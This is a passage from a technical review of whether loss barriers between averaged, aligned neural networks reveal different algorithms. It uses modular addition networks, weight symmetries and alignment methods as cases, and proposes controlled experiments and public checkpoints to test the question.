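where I is the identity matrix. If S rotates the plane containing one of the network's circles by an angle θ, the signal read from that circle shrinks by cos²(θ/2). It falls by half at 90° and disappears at 180°. In the extreme case S = −I, the averaged embedding table is zero, so the network gives the same logits for every sum. With p = 113, its loss is at least ln 113, or about 4.73. Reordering the hidden neurons can't help, because the two embedding tables still cancel.

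Attention heads have a similar freedom of their own. A head computes its attention scores from the product of its query matrix W_Q and its key matrix W_K. For any invertible matrix U,

(W_QU)(W_K(U⁻¹)ᵀ)ᵀ = W_QUU⁻¹W_Kᵀ = W_QW_Kᵀ.

The value matrix W_V and output matrix W_O also matter only through their product, so another invertible matrix T can cancel between them: (W_VT)(T⁻¹W_O) = W_VW_O. A head with a single query weight of 2 and a single key weight of 3 has a query-key product of 6. Weights of −2 and −3 give the same product, but averaging the two versions makes both weights zero.

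*Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) restates a theorem that these transformations and reordering the heads account for all the symmetries of a standard attention layer, apart from exceptional choices of weights. Adding position information to the embeddings does not change this. Rotary position encoding, which many recent language models use, allows far fewer transformations of the queries and keys.

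The theorem requires two layers to agree on every possible input, but a modular addition network receives only p² pairs, so more changes to its weights can leave its answers intact. In Zhong and colleagues' Model A, for example, attention is constant, so the query and key weights have no effect. If the averaged network used standard attention, however, averaging Model A with Model B would mix those weights into Model B's attention scores.

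### Alignments that include rotations

In *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025) aligned independently trained transformers by doing more than reordering neurons. The normalization layers in their models restrict S to orthogonal matrices (rotations and reflections) because these preserve a vector's length.

Their most successful method, learned matching, trains the alignment. It starts from the result of weight matching, blends the two networks at a random point near the middle of the path, and adjusts the alignment to lower the blend's training loss. After each adjustment, it converts the alignment matrices back to exact permutation and orthogonal matrices, so the aligned network still computes the same function.

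The table gives the loss barriers on test data. The vision transformers had six layers and classified small photographs, and the language models were small versions of GPT-2.

| Alignment | Vision, CIFAR-10 | Vision, CIFAR-100 | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.69 | 2.46 | 4.35 |
| Activation matching | 1.27 | 2.11 | 4.04 |
| Weight matching with an orthogonal matrix | 0.36 | 0.69 | 1.57 |
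| Learned matching, residual stream only reordered | 0.45 | 0.53 | 1.58 |
| Learned matching with an orthogonal matrix | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.41 |

Reordering only the residual stream leaves a barrier of 0.45 between the CIFAR-10 networks. The richer alignment removes this barrier without changing what either network computes, so the barrier was not evidence of different algorithms. The absence of a barrier does not prove that the algorithms are the same, and nobody has traced these networks' circuits. It is unclear whether the remaining barrier of 0.41 between the language models reflects different algorithms, partly because learned matching ran for only a quarter of a pass through the data.

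Theus and colleagues also examined the orthogonal matrix that weight matching produced for the vision transformers. Its rotation angles were spread almost evenly over a full turn, which suggests that training leaves the basis of the residual stream largely arbitrary. Two modular addition transformers could therefore represent the same circles in planes that do not line up.

Tran and colleagues tested how much transformations within attention heads contribute to the loss barrier. They took six-layer models with four heads per layer, reinitialized the first attention layer and retrained only that layer. Matching the order of the heads left, on average, between 62% and 91% of the original barrier, depending on the dataset and position encoding. Adding orthogonal transformations within each head reduced this to 10–16%, and fine-tuning the transformations reduced it to 7–12%. One possible reason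 the orthogonal step removed so much of the barrier is that weight decay discourages stretched versions of the same matrices, which have larger weights.

When they retrained entire models, the barrier disappeared only on small datasets. It remained on ImageNet and on three large text collections.

### Networks too narrow to match

In *Analyzing the Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity*, Zhan, Li and Wu (2025) study a case in which networks with the same function and the same kinds of neurons still have a barrier after alignment. They train a "student" network with m neurons to reproduce the outputs of a fixed "teacher" network. The teacher has M neurons, each of which applies ReLU to a different input coordinate, and adds up their outputs.

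In a perfect student, every active neuron is a scaled-down copy of one teacher neuron, and the scales of the copies of each teacher neuron add up to 1. Two perfect students can divide their neurons differently. Suppose the teacher has two neurons and the students have four:

| Student | Copies of teacher neuron 1 | Copies of teacher neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | one, at full scale | three, at one-third scale |
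| B | three, at one-third scale | one, at full scale |

Any pairing must match at least two neurons in A with neurons of the other type in B. If we pair the largest neurons of each type first and average the networks, the input (1, −1) gives an output of ⅔ instead of 1. The neurons averaged from two different types receive ⅙ from the first coordinate and −⅙ from the second, so they output 0. Every other pairing also gives an output less than 1 for this input.

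Zhan and colleagues assume that a student's extra neurons are distributed at random among the M types. With m = M, each type has one neuron, so the students match perfectly. With more neurons, the counts begin to differ between students, and the share of neurons with a partner is smallest at about m = 2M. In much wider students, the counts even out and the unmatched neurons become small. The aligned barrier falls as m approaches M, rises to a peak near 2M and falls again, a pattern called double descent. For large m, the barrier shrinks at least as fast as 1/√m, although the proof assumes that the matched neurons make up the same share of every type. Experiments on artificial data and MNIST showed a similar trend.

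In a modular addition network, frequencies play a similar role to the teacher's neurons. Suppose two networks use the same five frequencies, but one devotes 150 neurons to the first frequency and the other devotes 90. At least 60 of the 150 must then pair with neurons that are inactive or have another frequency. In the idealized squared networks, averaging reduces the contribution of such neurons to about one eighth. The location of the peak does not carry over, because neurons at the same frequency also differ in phase.

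### Weight decay and the optimizer

Weight decay, like width, affects barriers. Ito and colleagues found that very wide image classifiers could be averaged without alignment, but they mostly used a weight decay of 0.003. When they reduced it to 0.0001, large barriers returned.

Their explanation is that stronger weight decay leaves only a small share of neurons with large inputs. The active neurons in two networks are then rarely in the same positions, so each network's weights produce almost no output from the other's signals. With weaker weight decay, the signals interfere. Zhong and colleagues used much stronger weight decay than Yip and colleagues in their modular addition experiments, so barriers measured under the two setups could differ even when the networks use the same algorithm.

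The optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates, can have a similar effect. In *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity*, Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) constructed a small ReLU problem for which two optimizers, AdamW and Muon, reach separate regions of zero loss. Every path between the regions, straight or curved, has a barrier. But in a sufficiently wide two-layer network, all the perfect solutions that satisfy one optimizer's constraint on the weights form a connected set. Whether the separate regions count as different algorithms depends on the definition of an algorithm, but anyone comparing networks trained with different optimizers would also have to consider that the optimizers may have caused the barrier.

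### Weakened activations

Averaging can also reduce the strength of the signals inside a network. In *REPAIR*, Jordan, Sedghi and colleagues explain this with a short calculation. Suppose matched neurons in the first layer receive inputs X₁ and X₂ with equal variance and correlation r. The input to the averaged neuron has variance

Var(½(X₁ + X₂)) = ½(1 + r) Var(X₁).

Aligned neurons in the image classifiers typically had a correlation of about 0.4, so averaging them reduces the variance of their activity by 30%. This calculation is exact only for the first layer, but the loss of variance appears to accumulate with depth. In an averaged network with 35 layers, activity in the last layers was nearly constant, so the network could barely distinguish between inputs.

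The correction rescales and shifts each neuron's input so that its mean and standard deviation match the values interpolated from the original networks. For a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, this raised accuracy at the midpoint between the aligned networks from 66.0% to 94.1%, compared with 95.5% for the original networks. For a ResNet50 on ImageNet, it raised accuracy from below 1% to 56.5%, which still left a barrier of about 20 percentage points.

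The effect depends strongly on the type of normalization layer. The table shows the accuracy at the midpoint between aligned ResNet-20 networks eight times the standard width.

| Normalization | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Batch normalization, with statistics stored during training | 32.3% | 90% or more (94.4%) |
| Layer normalization, recalculated for each input | 90.3% | 93.2% |

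Most of the gap between the two averaged networks therefore came from how they normalized their activations. This also helps explain why Ainsworth and colleagues, who used layer normalization, found much lower barriers than earlier work on standard ResNets. But the correction changes the averaged weights, so the corrected network no longer lies on the straight path. Jordan and colleagues acknowledge that their results go beyond the conjecture about neuron order.

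The same shrinkage occurs when modular addition networks share a frequency but their matched neurons differ in phase. The correlation between two waves of equal frequency and height is the cosine of their phase difference, so a correlation of 0.4 corresponds to a difference of about 66°, and averaging the waves leaves 84% of their height. These networks have only one hidden layer, so the shrinkage cannot build up across layers. If matched neurons have different frequencies, rescaling strengthens both waves but does not separate them.

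Weakened activations do not fully explain the barriers that remain after alignment. Kiss and colleagues used ResNet-20 networks with layer normalization, which should limit this weakening. Large barriers remained after weight matching at the standard width and at twice that width. In their wider networks, accuracy still dropped towards the midpoint, and rescaling the logits could not restore it.

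They also investigated the small rise in accuracy near each end of the aligned path. It did not appear when they moved the same distance towards a random point, so it depends on the direction of the other trained network. Yet the blend was barely more likely to switch to that network's answers than to those of an unrelated third network. Modular addition networks that already answer every sum correctly cannot show this rise, but networks compared earlier in training could, such as those that Lin and Wang stopped at 95%.

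### A search that misses the best alignment

Let B(π) be the barrier between network A and network B after an alignment π. A search finds one alignment, π̂, and the smallest possible barrier satisfies

min B(π) ≤ B(π̂).

A measured barrier is only an upper bound on the smallest barrier that any alignment would give. A value near zero means the search has found a suitable alignment, but if the value is high, a better alignment may still exist.

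Theus and colleagues saw this happen with their vision transformers. When learned matching started from the weight-matching result, the barrier reached zero within one or two passes through the data, but when learned matching started without any alignment, a barrier remained after 15 passes. Both searches used the same kind of network and allowed the same transformations, so the difference came from the starting point.

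A search that aligns two networks by changing the basis in small steps could fail to reach the right alignment, because some alignments are not connected to each other. No continuous path of invertible matrices leads from a rotation to a reflection, since the determinant would have to pass through zero. According to *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry*, perfect solutions of certain linear networks are separated in this way, and a permutation can move a solution from one part to the other.

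The order of heads that brings the weights closest together does not always have the lowest loss barrier. With four heads there are only 24 possible orders, so Tran and colleagues could test them all. The order their method chose ranked between about second and fifth on average by loss barrier, though its barrier was close to the lowest.

Researchers have drawn different conclusions from failed searches for a permutation that removes the barrier between two networks. According to *Random initialisations performing above chance and how to find them* (2022), such a failure between two narrow networks suggests that their solutions are genuinely different. Ainsworth and colleagues were more cautious about a similar result, saying that their search might have failed or that narrow networks might have other symmetries. Tran and colleagues add that there is generally no principled way to certify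 that an alignment is the best one, which makes it hard to show that two large models are not linearly connected.

### What a small network can settle exactly

A modular addition network is small enough for researchers to check several of these causes without sampling or approximation.

| Possible cause | What they can determine exactly | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Different bases | Whether the matrix products that do not depend on the basis are equal | Which basis gives the lowest barrier if the products differ |
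| Order of attention heads | The barrier for every order, with the rest of the alignment fixed | Whether another alignment of the remaining weights would do better |
| Unequal numbers of neurons | How many neurons each network has at each clear frequency | Whether the barrier would disappear in wider networks |
| Weakened activations | Each neuron's mean and variance over all p² sums, and the loss after rescaling | What causes any barrier that is left |
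| Order of hidden neurons | The closest order in weight space, for one hidden layer and a fixed basis | Which order gives the lowest barrier |

The last uncertainty is the hardest to remove because a layer of 512 neurons has about 10¹¹⁶⁶ possible orders, too many to test. A proof that every order leaves a barrier would remove this uncertainty. The calculation for idealized networks with no common frequency provides a lower bound of this kind, but it relies on squared activations and exact waves.

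Multiplying out the matrices removes the choice of basis, but a low barrier between the networks' products does not establish a low barrier between their original weights. In the one-weight attention head, both versions have a product of 6, so averaging the products gives 6, but averaging the weights first gives a product of zero.

Networks with one hidden layer and one-hot inputs avoid most of these complications because they have no residual stream or attention heads. Besides reordering neurons, some other weight changes still leave their outputs the same. A ReLU neuron computes the same thing if we double its input weights and halve its output weights. A squared neuron, like those in Gromov's solution, also computes the same thing if we flip the sign of all its input weights. Researchers can remove these two symmetries exactly by putting every neuron on a common scale and testing both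 signs for each possible pair of neurons.

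## What a controlled test needs and what each result would show

To test whether loss barriers reveal mechanisms, researchers need pairs of networks that differ in one known respect at a time. Earlier work supplies most of the parts of such a test, but nobody appears to have combined them. The design here is a proposal, and most of its predictions come from the calculation for idealized squared networks.

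### Three levels of mechanism

All perfect adders are mechanistically similar under the invariance definition of Lubana and colleagues, because each depends on both a and b. If no alignment could remove the barrier between two of them, that would contradict the conjecture as stated.

The same adders can differ as circuits. One may follow the Clock's steps and another the Pizza's, or they may use different frequencies. They may also spread the work over different numbers of neurons. *Grokking Can Be Steered* compares networks trained modulo 31 from the same data and starting weights, with 256 neurons in the first hidden layer. It computes an effective number of neurons,

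(Σaⱼ)² / Σaⱼ²,

where aⱼ is the size of neuron j's outgoing weights. This equals 256 if all the sizes are equal and 1 if only one neuron has any outgoing weight. Ordinary training gave about 154 effective neurons. When the researchers rescaled every neuron's gradient to the same length, they got about 254, and the network still used the same kind of Fourier computation.

At a more abstract level, Clock and Pizza networks match again, because the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem of McCracken and colleagues describes both. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* describes the two extremes of abstraction. All correct adders match if we treat a whole network as one step that turns a and b into their sum, but only identical networks match if we treat every weight as a separate part.

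| Level | Two Clocks with different frequencies | A Clock and a Pizza with the same frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| Which inputs the network depends on | Same | Same |
| Circuit | Same steps, different frequencies | Different steps |
| Abstract algorithm | Same | Same |

The simplest definition of a mechanism for this test is the steps a circuit carries out at one frequency, with the frequencies recorded separately. Two Clocks then count as the same mechanism even if their frequencies differ, but a Clock and a Pizza do not. A researcher who considers frequency part of the mechanism can relabel the pairs of networks and reuse the measurements.

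### Putting both networks on one loss surface

Zhong and colleagues trained their Clock and Pizza networks with different attention settings, so the loss along the line between the two depends on which setting the interpolated networks use. One could instead train both kinds at the same intermediate attention rate, close to the transition where both appear, so that the whole path has one setting. But networks near the transition may be hybrids, so researchers would have to isolate and label each circle before measuring barriers.

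They could also convert a network with constant attention into one with standard attention. Constant attention gives each of the two numbers a weight of 1. In standard attention, the weights must add up to 1, and if all the query weights are zero, every attention score is zero and each number gets a weight of ½. Doubling the value weights makes up the difference:

½(x_a + x_b)(2W_V)W_O = (x_a + x_b)W_VW_O,

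where x_a and x_b are the embeddings of the two numbers, including any position vectors. The converted network gives exactly the same logits as before. If the network also reads an equals sign, each of the three weights is ⅓ and the values must be tripled.

The key weights have no effect in the converted network, so they can take any values, but the choice changes the path between the networks. If the Pizza's query and key weights are both zero, the Clock's query and key weights are both halved at the midpoint, and its attention scores fall to a quarter, ignoring changes in the embeddings. If the Pizza instead has the Clock's key weights, with its query weights still zero, the scores fall only to a half. A fair measurement should use the key weights that give the lowest barrier, since all choices compute the same function.

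Networks without attention are easier to compare. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) that adds the embeddings of a and b computes W(E_a + E_b) = WE_a + WE_b in its first layer. An MLP that concatenates them can compute the same thing by using a copy of W for each input. The conversion is exact and needs no rescaling. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues compare disc networks, in which each neuron has equal phases for a and b, with torus networks, in which the phases vary independently. Converting the disc networks this way puts them on the same loss surface as the torus networks.

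### Matching the frequencies

The published Clock and Pizza networks would make a poor first test even if they shared a loss surface. They have different sets of frequencies, so a barrier between them could come from the difference in either frequencies or algorithms.

Matched pairs are rare but can be found. With p = 59, there are 3,654 possible sets of three frequencies. Multiplying every number by a constant modulo 59 can turn a network's set into any of 29 sets, so the sets form 126 groups whose members differ only by relabeling. If every set is equally likely, 20 Clocks and 20 Pizzas with three frequencies each give 400 pairs, of which about three should match after relabeling. The matched frequencies may still differ in strength.

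Repeated runs from one seed may give closer matches. The two same-seed runs described in *Grokking on modular addition* share four frequencies and differ in one. But such runs start from the same weights, so they are not fully independent. A smaller modulus would also make matches more common, but networks may then fail to generalize. Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, found that transformers trained modulo 11, 13 and 17 did not grok within 50,000 steps.

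Schiffman's work also suggests a way to control how many frequencies a network uses. Three two-layer transformers trained modulo 53 generalized after about 800 epochs. They kept adding frequencies when weight decay was left on, approaching the maximum of 26 by epoch 20,000, but the number stayed low when it was switched off soon after grokking. Two networks that each use nearly every frequency share nearly all of them.

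Weight decay can favor using several frequencies because dividing the work between them can reduce the total penalty. Suppose that two frequencies contribute equally to the correct answer's lead, and that the penalty on each is the square of its strength. One frequency at strength 1 has a penalty of 1, while two at strength ½ have a total penalty of ½. But in a network with several layers, a frequency's strength is a product of several sets of weights, so the squared size of those weights grows more slowly than the square of the strength. With three or more sets, weight decay could then favor fewer frequencies. In the modulo 53 run from *Grokking on modular addition*, which had the same weight decay and number of epochs as Schiffman's, four frequencies still made up 96% of the embedding's variation at the end. But that run had one layer, while Schiffman's had two layers and dropout (randomly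 switching off units during training), and the two counts come from different parts of the network. Researchers would therefore have to check the frequencies in their own networks.

### Pairs and predictions

The table compares two explanations of the barriers that remain after alignment. Under the detector claim, barriers appear if and only if the networks' mechanisms differ. This is stronger than the conjecture by Lubana and colleagues, which allows networks with different mechanisms to have no barrier between them. Under the frequency account, barriers depend mainly on whether the networks share their frequencies and how confident their predictions are.

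| Pair | Detector claim | Frequency account | What a barrier would mean | What no barrier would mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Branches of one run | No barrier | No barrier if the frequencies stay the same | The branches changed frequency, or something else raises the loss | The procedure works on an easy case |
| Independent runs, same mechanism and frequencies | No barrier | No barrier | A false alarm, perhaps from poor alignment | The alignment is good enough to interpret other pairs |
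| Same mechanism, different frequencies | No barrier | A barrier in loss, but little or none in accuracy | A false alarm caused by frequency | The frequency account fails for trained networks |
| Clock and Pizza, same frequencies | Barrier | Little or no barrier | Support for the detector claim, if matched pairs of one mechanism have no barrier | A miss, or Clock and Pizza are one mechanism |
| Disc and torus, same frequencies | Barrier | Little or no barrier | Differences in phase can cause barriers | A miss between two clearly different circuits |
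| Clock and Pizza, different frequencies | Barrier | Barrier | Little, because both explanations predict it | Both explanations are wrong for this pair |

The two explanations make opposite predictions for the third, fourth and fifth pairs. Researchers who compared randomly chosen Clocks and Pizzas would mostly get the last pair, and could mistake an effect of frequency for an effect of algorithm.

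Disc and torus networks with one-hot inputs are the best place to start. In earlier experiments, networks with one-hot inputs learned every frequency, so there is no need to search for matched pairs. The labels are also less disputed, since Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues find a clear difference between the two kinds of circuit even though they consider the overall algorithm the same. With squared activations, the experiment would directly test the calculated prediction that the barrier is negligible. With ReLU, it would show whether that prediction also holds for more typical networks.

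*Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2025) reports that in image classifiers, the later two branches of a training run split, the lower the loss along the line between them. Branching a modular addition network could help explain why. In the modulo 113 run from *Grokking on modular addition*, a clean circle appeared at frequency 34 by epoch 4,100, and the other three appeared at epochs 8,400, 9,600 and 10,300. Branches that split before these points may settle on different frequencies, while later branches should keep the same ones. If the barrier disappears when the frequencies become fixed, that would support the view that different frequencies cause it. If it disappears much earlier or later, shared training probably matters for another reason.

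A similar experiment could isolate the effect of the number of neurons. *Grokking Can Be Steered* describes networks that had already learned to add and were then trained for another 30,000 epochs with either the same learning rule or a different one. Switching to a rule that equalizes gradient lengths spread the existing circuit over more neurons, while test accuracy stayed above 95%. If the frequencies also stay the same, a loss barrier between the network before the switch and the network after it would show that spreading the same algorithm over more neurons can create a barrier.

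### Scoring false alarms and misses

A false alarm is a barrier between two networks with the same mechanism, and a miss is the absence of a barrier between networks with different mechanisms. Only false alarms contradict the conjecture by Lubana and colleagues, but misses make a low barrier weaker evidence that two networks share a mechanism.

Both rates depend on how large a barrier must be to count. Researchers could set this cutoff using independent pairs with the same mechanism and frequencies, because the barriers in those pairs show how much loss remains when alignment is imperfect. They could also avoid a cutoff by calculating how often a randomly chosen pair with different mechanisms has a higher barrier than a randomly chosen pair with the same mechanism. A result of 1 means barriers separate the two groups perfectly, and ½ means they do no better than chance.

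The choice of pairs can make a useless detector look perfect. Suppose a study compares 20 pairs of Clock branches, which share their frequencies and neuron order, with 20 pairs of a Clock and an independently trained Pizza, which share neither. The score could be 1 even if the algorithm has no effect on the barrier. If the study instead compares pairs of Clocks at different frequencies with Clock-Pizza pairs at the same frequencies, the frequency account predicts a score close to 0. Researchers should therefore report the score separately for each level of frequency overlap.

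More confident networks can have much lower barriers, so a test also needs to control for confidence. Researchers could multiply each network's output weights by a constant so that all the networks have the same loss before averaging. It would also be useful to report barriers in both loss and accuracy, before and after alignment, and the loss after rescaling the averaged network's logits.

The number of pairs can also overstate the amount of evidence. Twenty networks form 190 pairs, but each network appears in 19 of them, so one unusual network could affect all 19. To estimate uncertainty, researchers should resample the networks rather than the pairs.

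### Following the computation along the path

Measuring distance irrelevance along the path between a Clock and a Pizza can show where the interpolated network stops resembling one and starts resembling the other, which barrier height alone cannot. Distance irrelevance is low when the logit for the right answer depends mainly on a − b. If it changes gradually while the loss stays low, the two networks are probably ends of a continuous range. If the loss peaks where distance irrelevance changes sharply, there may be a real boundary between the two algorithms.

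Distance irrelevance can also change sharply without meaning anything, because it compares the effect of a − b with all other variation in the logit. On the aligned path between the idealized disc network P and torus network C, the right answer's logit depends only on a − b, so distance irrelevance is zero at every point before C and undefined at C. In trained networks, it would rise once the effect of a − b became smaller than the noise.

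A better companion measure is the size of the a − b wave relative to the constant part of the logit at each frequency. For the idealized pair, this ratio is 1 at P, 0.70 at the aligned midpoint and 0 at C, which correctly shows a gradual change.

Researchers should also track the strength of each frequency. In squared networks, the calculation predicts that frequencies present only in network A shrink as (1 − λ)³, while well-aligned shared frequencies keep most of their strength. If the logits follow these curves, the frequency account explains the barrier's height and how it arises. Isolating one circle at a time would show whether the blend still follows the Clock's steps at some frequencies and the Pizza's at others.

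### Detectors that do not use barriers

Schiffman's method, Algorithmic Core Extraction, searches for a small set of directions in a network's activations that the task depends on. It records the activations H on many inputs and the Jacobian J, which measures how much small changes in the activations affect the outputs. It applies a singular value decomposition to HJᵀ to find directions that are active and also affect the outputs. A set of directions is sufficient if the network still works when only those directions remain, and necessary if performance drops to about chance without them. Schiffman calls a set that passes both tests a core.

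To test the method, Schiffman trained three one-layer transformers to predict a simple random process with four states. Each network had 64 activation dimensions and a three-dimensional core.

| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| Accuracy of the full networks | 74.8% |
| Accuracy with only the core | 74.8% |
| Accuracy without the core | 24% to 26% (chance is 25%) |
| Angles between the cores of different networks | 76° to 89° |
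| Correlations after the best linear matching | 0.93 to 0.999 |

The cores lay in almost unrelated directions but carried nearly the same information. A linear rule fitted inside each core also recovered the known dynamics of the random process. The correlations alone would be weaker evidence, because even random three-dimensional subspaces had a first correlation of 0.89. The third correlation, however, was 0.95 for the cores and only 0.16 for the random subspaces.

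Schiffman suggests that averaging fails between networks whose cores point in such different directions, and that cores could help predict which networks can be merged. But the angles depend partly on each network's arbitrary basis, and a better alignment might correct for that. Schiffman did not measure loss barriers.

For modular addition, Schiffman averaged the core activations over all test pairs with the same answer and fitted a linear rule for moving from one answer to the next. In networks that had generalized, this rule consisted of rotations at particular frequencies, and the frequencies differed between networks. Averaging over pairs with the same answer removes the dependence on a − b, so a Clock and a Pizza at the same frequency should give the same rotation. In this form, the method would detect differences in frequency but would not distinguish a Clock from a Pizza.

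*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* compares two networks without needing to identify their algorithms. It makes variants of each network by altering parts that do not affect the network's behavior, then checks whether a network's internal representations are closer to those of its own variant or to those of the other network. Two sets of representations are closer the better a linear map can turn one into the other. The score, called congruity, is 1 if each network is closer to its own variant half the time and 0 if each network is always closer to its own variant.

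The main test of congruity used six hand-written algorithms for checking whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four algorithms sorted the list and two counted its elements. The researchers built 100 transformers for each algorithm, all at least 96% accurate. Congruity was high between networks with the same algorithm, averaged 0.43 within the sorting group, and averaged 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms. The score can therefore reflect degrees of similarity as well as exact matches.

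The researchers also compared language models on the task of working out which of two people receives something. Earlier studies had found that GPT-2 models use one circuit for this task and Pythia models use another. Congruity averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them, although two pairs from different families scored unexpectedly high.

None of these experiments included modular addition, but the method should be able to distinguish a disc network from a torus network. The hidden layer of an adding MLP responds identically to (a, b) and (b, a), so no map can recover a alone from it. A torus network's hidden layer generally preserves that information. Congruity would probably also be low between two Clocks at different frequencies, because waves at different frequencies are not linear functions of each other.

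| Only difference between the networks | Aligned barrier in idealized networks | Core rotations | Congruity of hidden layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequencies | Small barrier in loss | Different | Probably low |
| Disc or torus | Almost none | Same | Probably low |

If these predictions hold, the three methods would disagree in informative ways. The level at which congruity compares networks depends on which changes count as making a variant. If relabeling counts, frequency becomes an implementation detail. But a network could then be as far from its own relabeled variants as from any other network, which would raise the score without showing a shared algorithm. Relabeling both networks beforehand so that their frequencies match would avoid this.

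### Public networks to start from

Researchers can reuse some existing networks instead of training them all from scratch. The code repository of Zhong and colleagues contains the original Pizza and Clock networks as model_p99zdpze51.pt and model_l8k1hzciux.pt. *Grokking on modular addition* provides two complete training runs with a checkpoint every 100 epochs. Another public model, *Grokking Modular Addition Transformer*, includes a list of its main frequencies. Nanda and colleagues also provide their training code.

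| Network | Modulus | Main frequencies | What is available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pizza (Zhong and colleagues) | 59 | 3, 17, 44 | Trained weights |
| Clock (Zhong and colleagues) | 59 | 21 and others | Trained weights |
| First run in *Grokking on modular addition* | 53 | 2, 9, 20, 25 | 200 checkpoints |
| Second run in *Grokking on modular addition* | 113 | 21, 26, 34, 44 | 400 checkpoints |
| *Grokking Modular Addition Transformer* | Probably 113 | 9, 33, 36, 38, 55 | Trained model |
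| Main network of Nanda and colleagues | 113 | 14, 35, 41, 42, 52 | Training code |

The last three networks have no frequency in common, so if their architectures and moduli match, they could be used for a first measurement of barriers between networks with different frequencies. The 400 checkpoints are suitable for branching, although researchers should check whether they include the optimizer's state. No two of these networks form a Clock and Pizza pair with the same frequencies.

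Training new networks takes little compute. The modulo 113 run took about 21 minutes on one L4 GPU, so 40 such runs would take about 14 hours.

### Whether the results would carry over to large networks

Small networks should be informative partly because the claim that loss barriers detect different algorithms is general. If it fails for networks whose circuits are known, a barrier between two large networks cannot by itself show that they use different algorithms. Researchers seldom know which algorithms large networks use, so they cannot directly measure false alarms and misses there.

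Different weights may also carry out equivalent computations in large networks, which could cause the same false alarms. Schiffman extracted cores from six language models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. In each, a single direction largely controlled whether the model chose a singular or plural verb. Reversing the activations along that direction made the models consistently choose the wrong form. Positions along this direction correlated at 0.62 to 0.94 between models from different families, despite different architectures and training data.

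The same finding can support the opposite view, that modular addition exaggerates the false-alarm rate. Modular addition has dozens of interchangeable frequencies, and a network learns an almost arbitrary subset of them, whereas grammatical number seems to have one dominant representation that different models share. If most features of language are like grammatical number, large networks may have fewer barriers of the kind that mismatched frequencies cause.

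Tian and colleagues give other reasons for caution about their modular arithmetic results. The data contain no noise, and noise in real data could make regions of low loss less clean. Their account of what a network learns relies on symmetries of addition that other tasks may lack. They also trained on half of all possible examples, which is rarely feasible in practice.

Large networks also perform many tasks at once. A barrier in average loss could come from a few of these tasks while the computation of interest still works after the weights are averaged. A damaged circuit might also barely change the average loss if it matters for only a few inputs. Researchers can check every answer in a modular addition table, but in a language model they would need a separate test set for each behavior they want to compare.

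A negative result would therefore generalize to larger networks better than a positive one. If researchers could not identify algorithms from loss barriers in modular addition, they would need independent evidence before relying on barriers in larger networks. A positive result would show only that barriers can work when the task is small, the data are complete and the frequencies match.

The 600 transformers built to check lists of numbers could serve as an intermediate test, because their algorithms are known and do not depend on frequencies. Their architectures vary, but researchers could train more of them with a common architecture and measure the loss barriers between networks that sort and networks that count. If barriers reliably distinguished these two algorithms but did not distinguish algorithms in modular addition, the likely reason would be that modular addition networks can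 use interchangeable frequencies.
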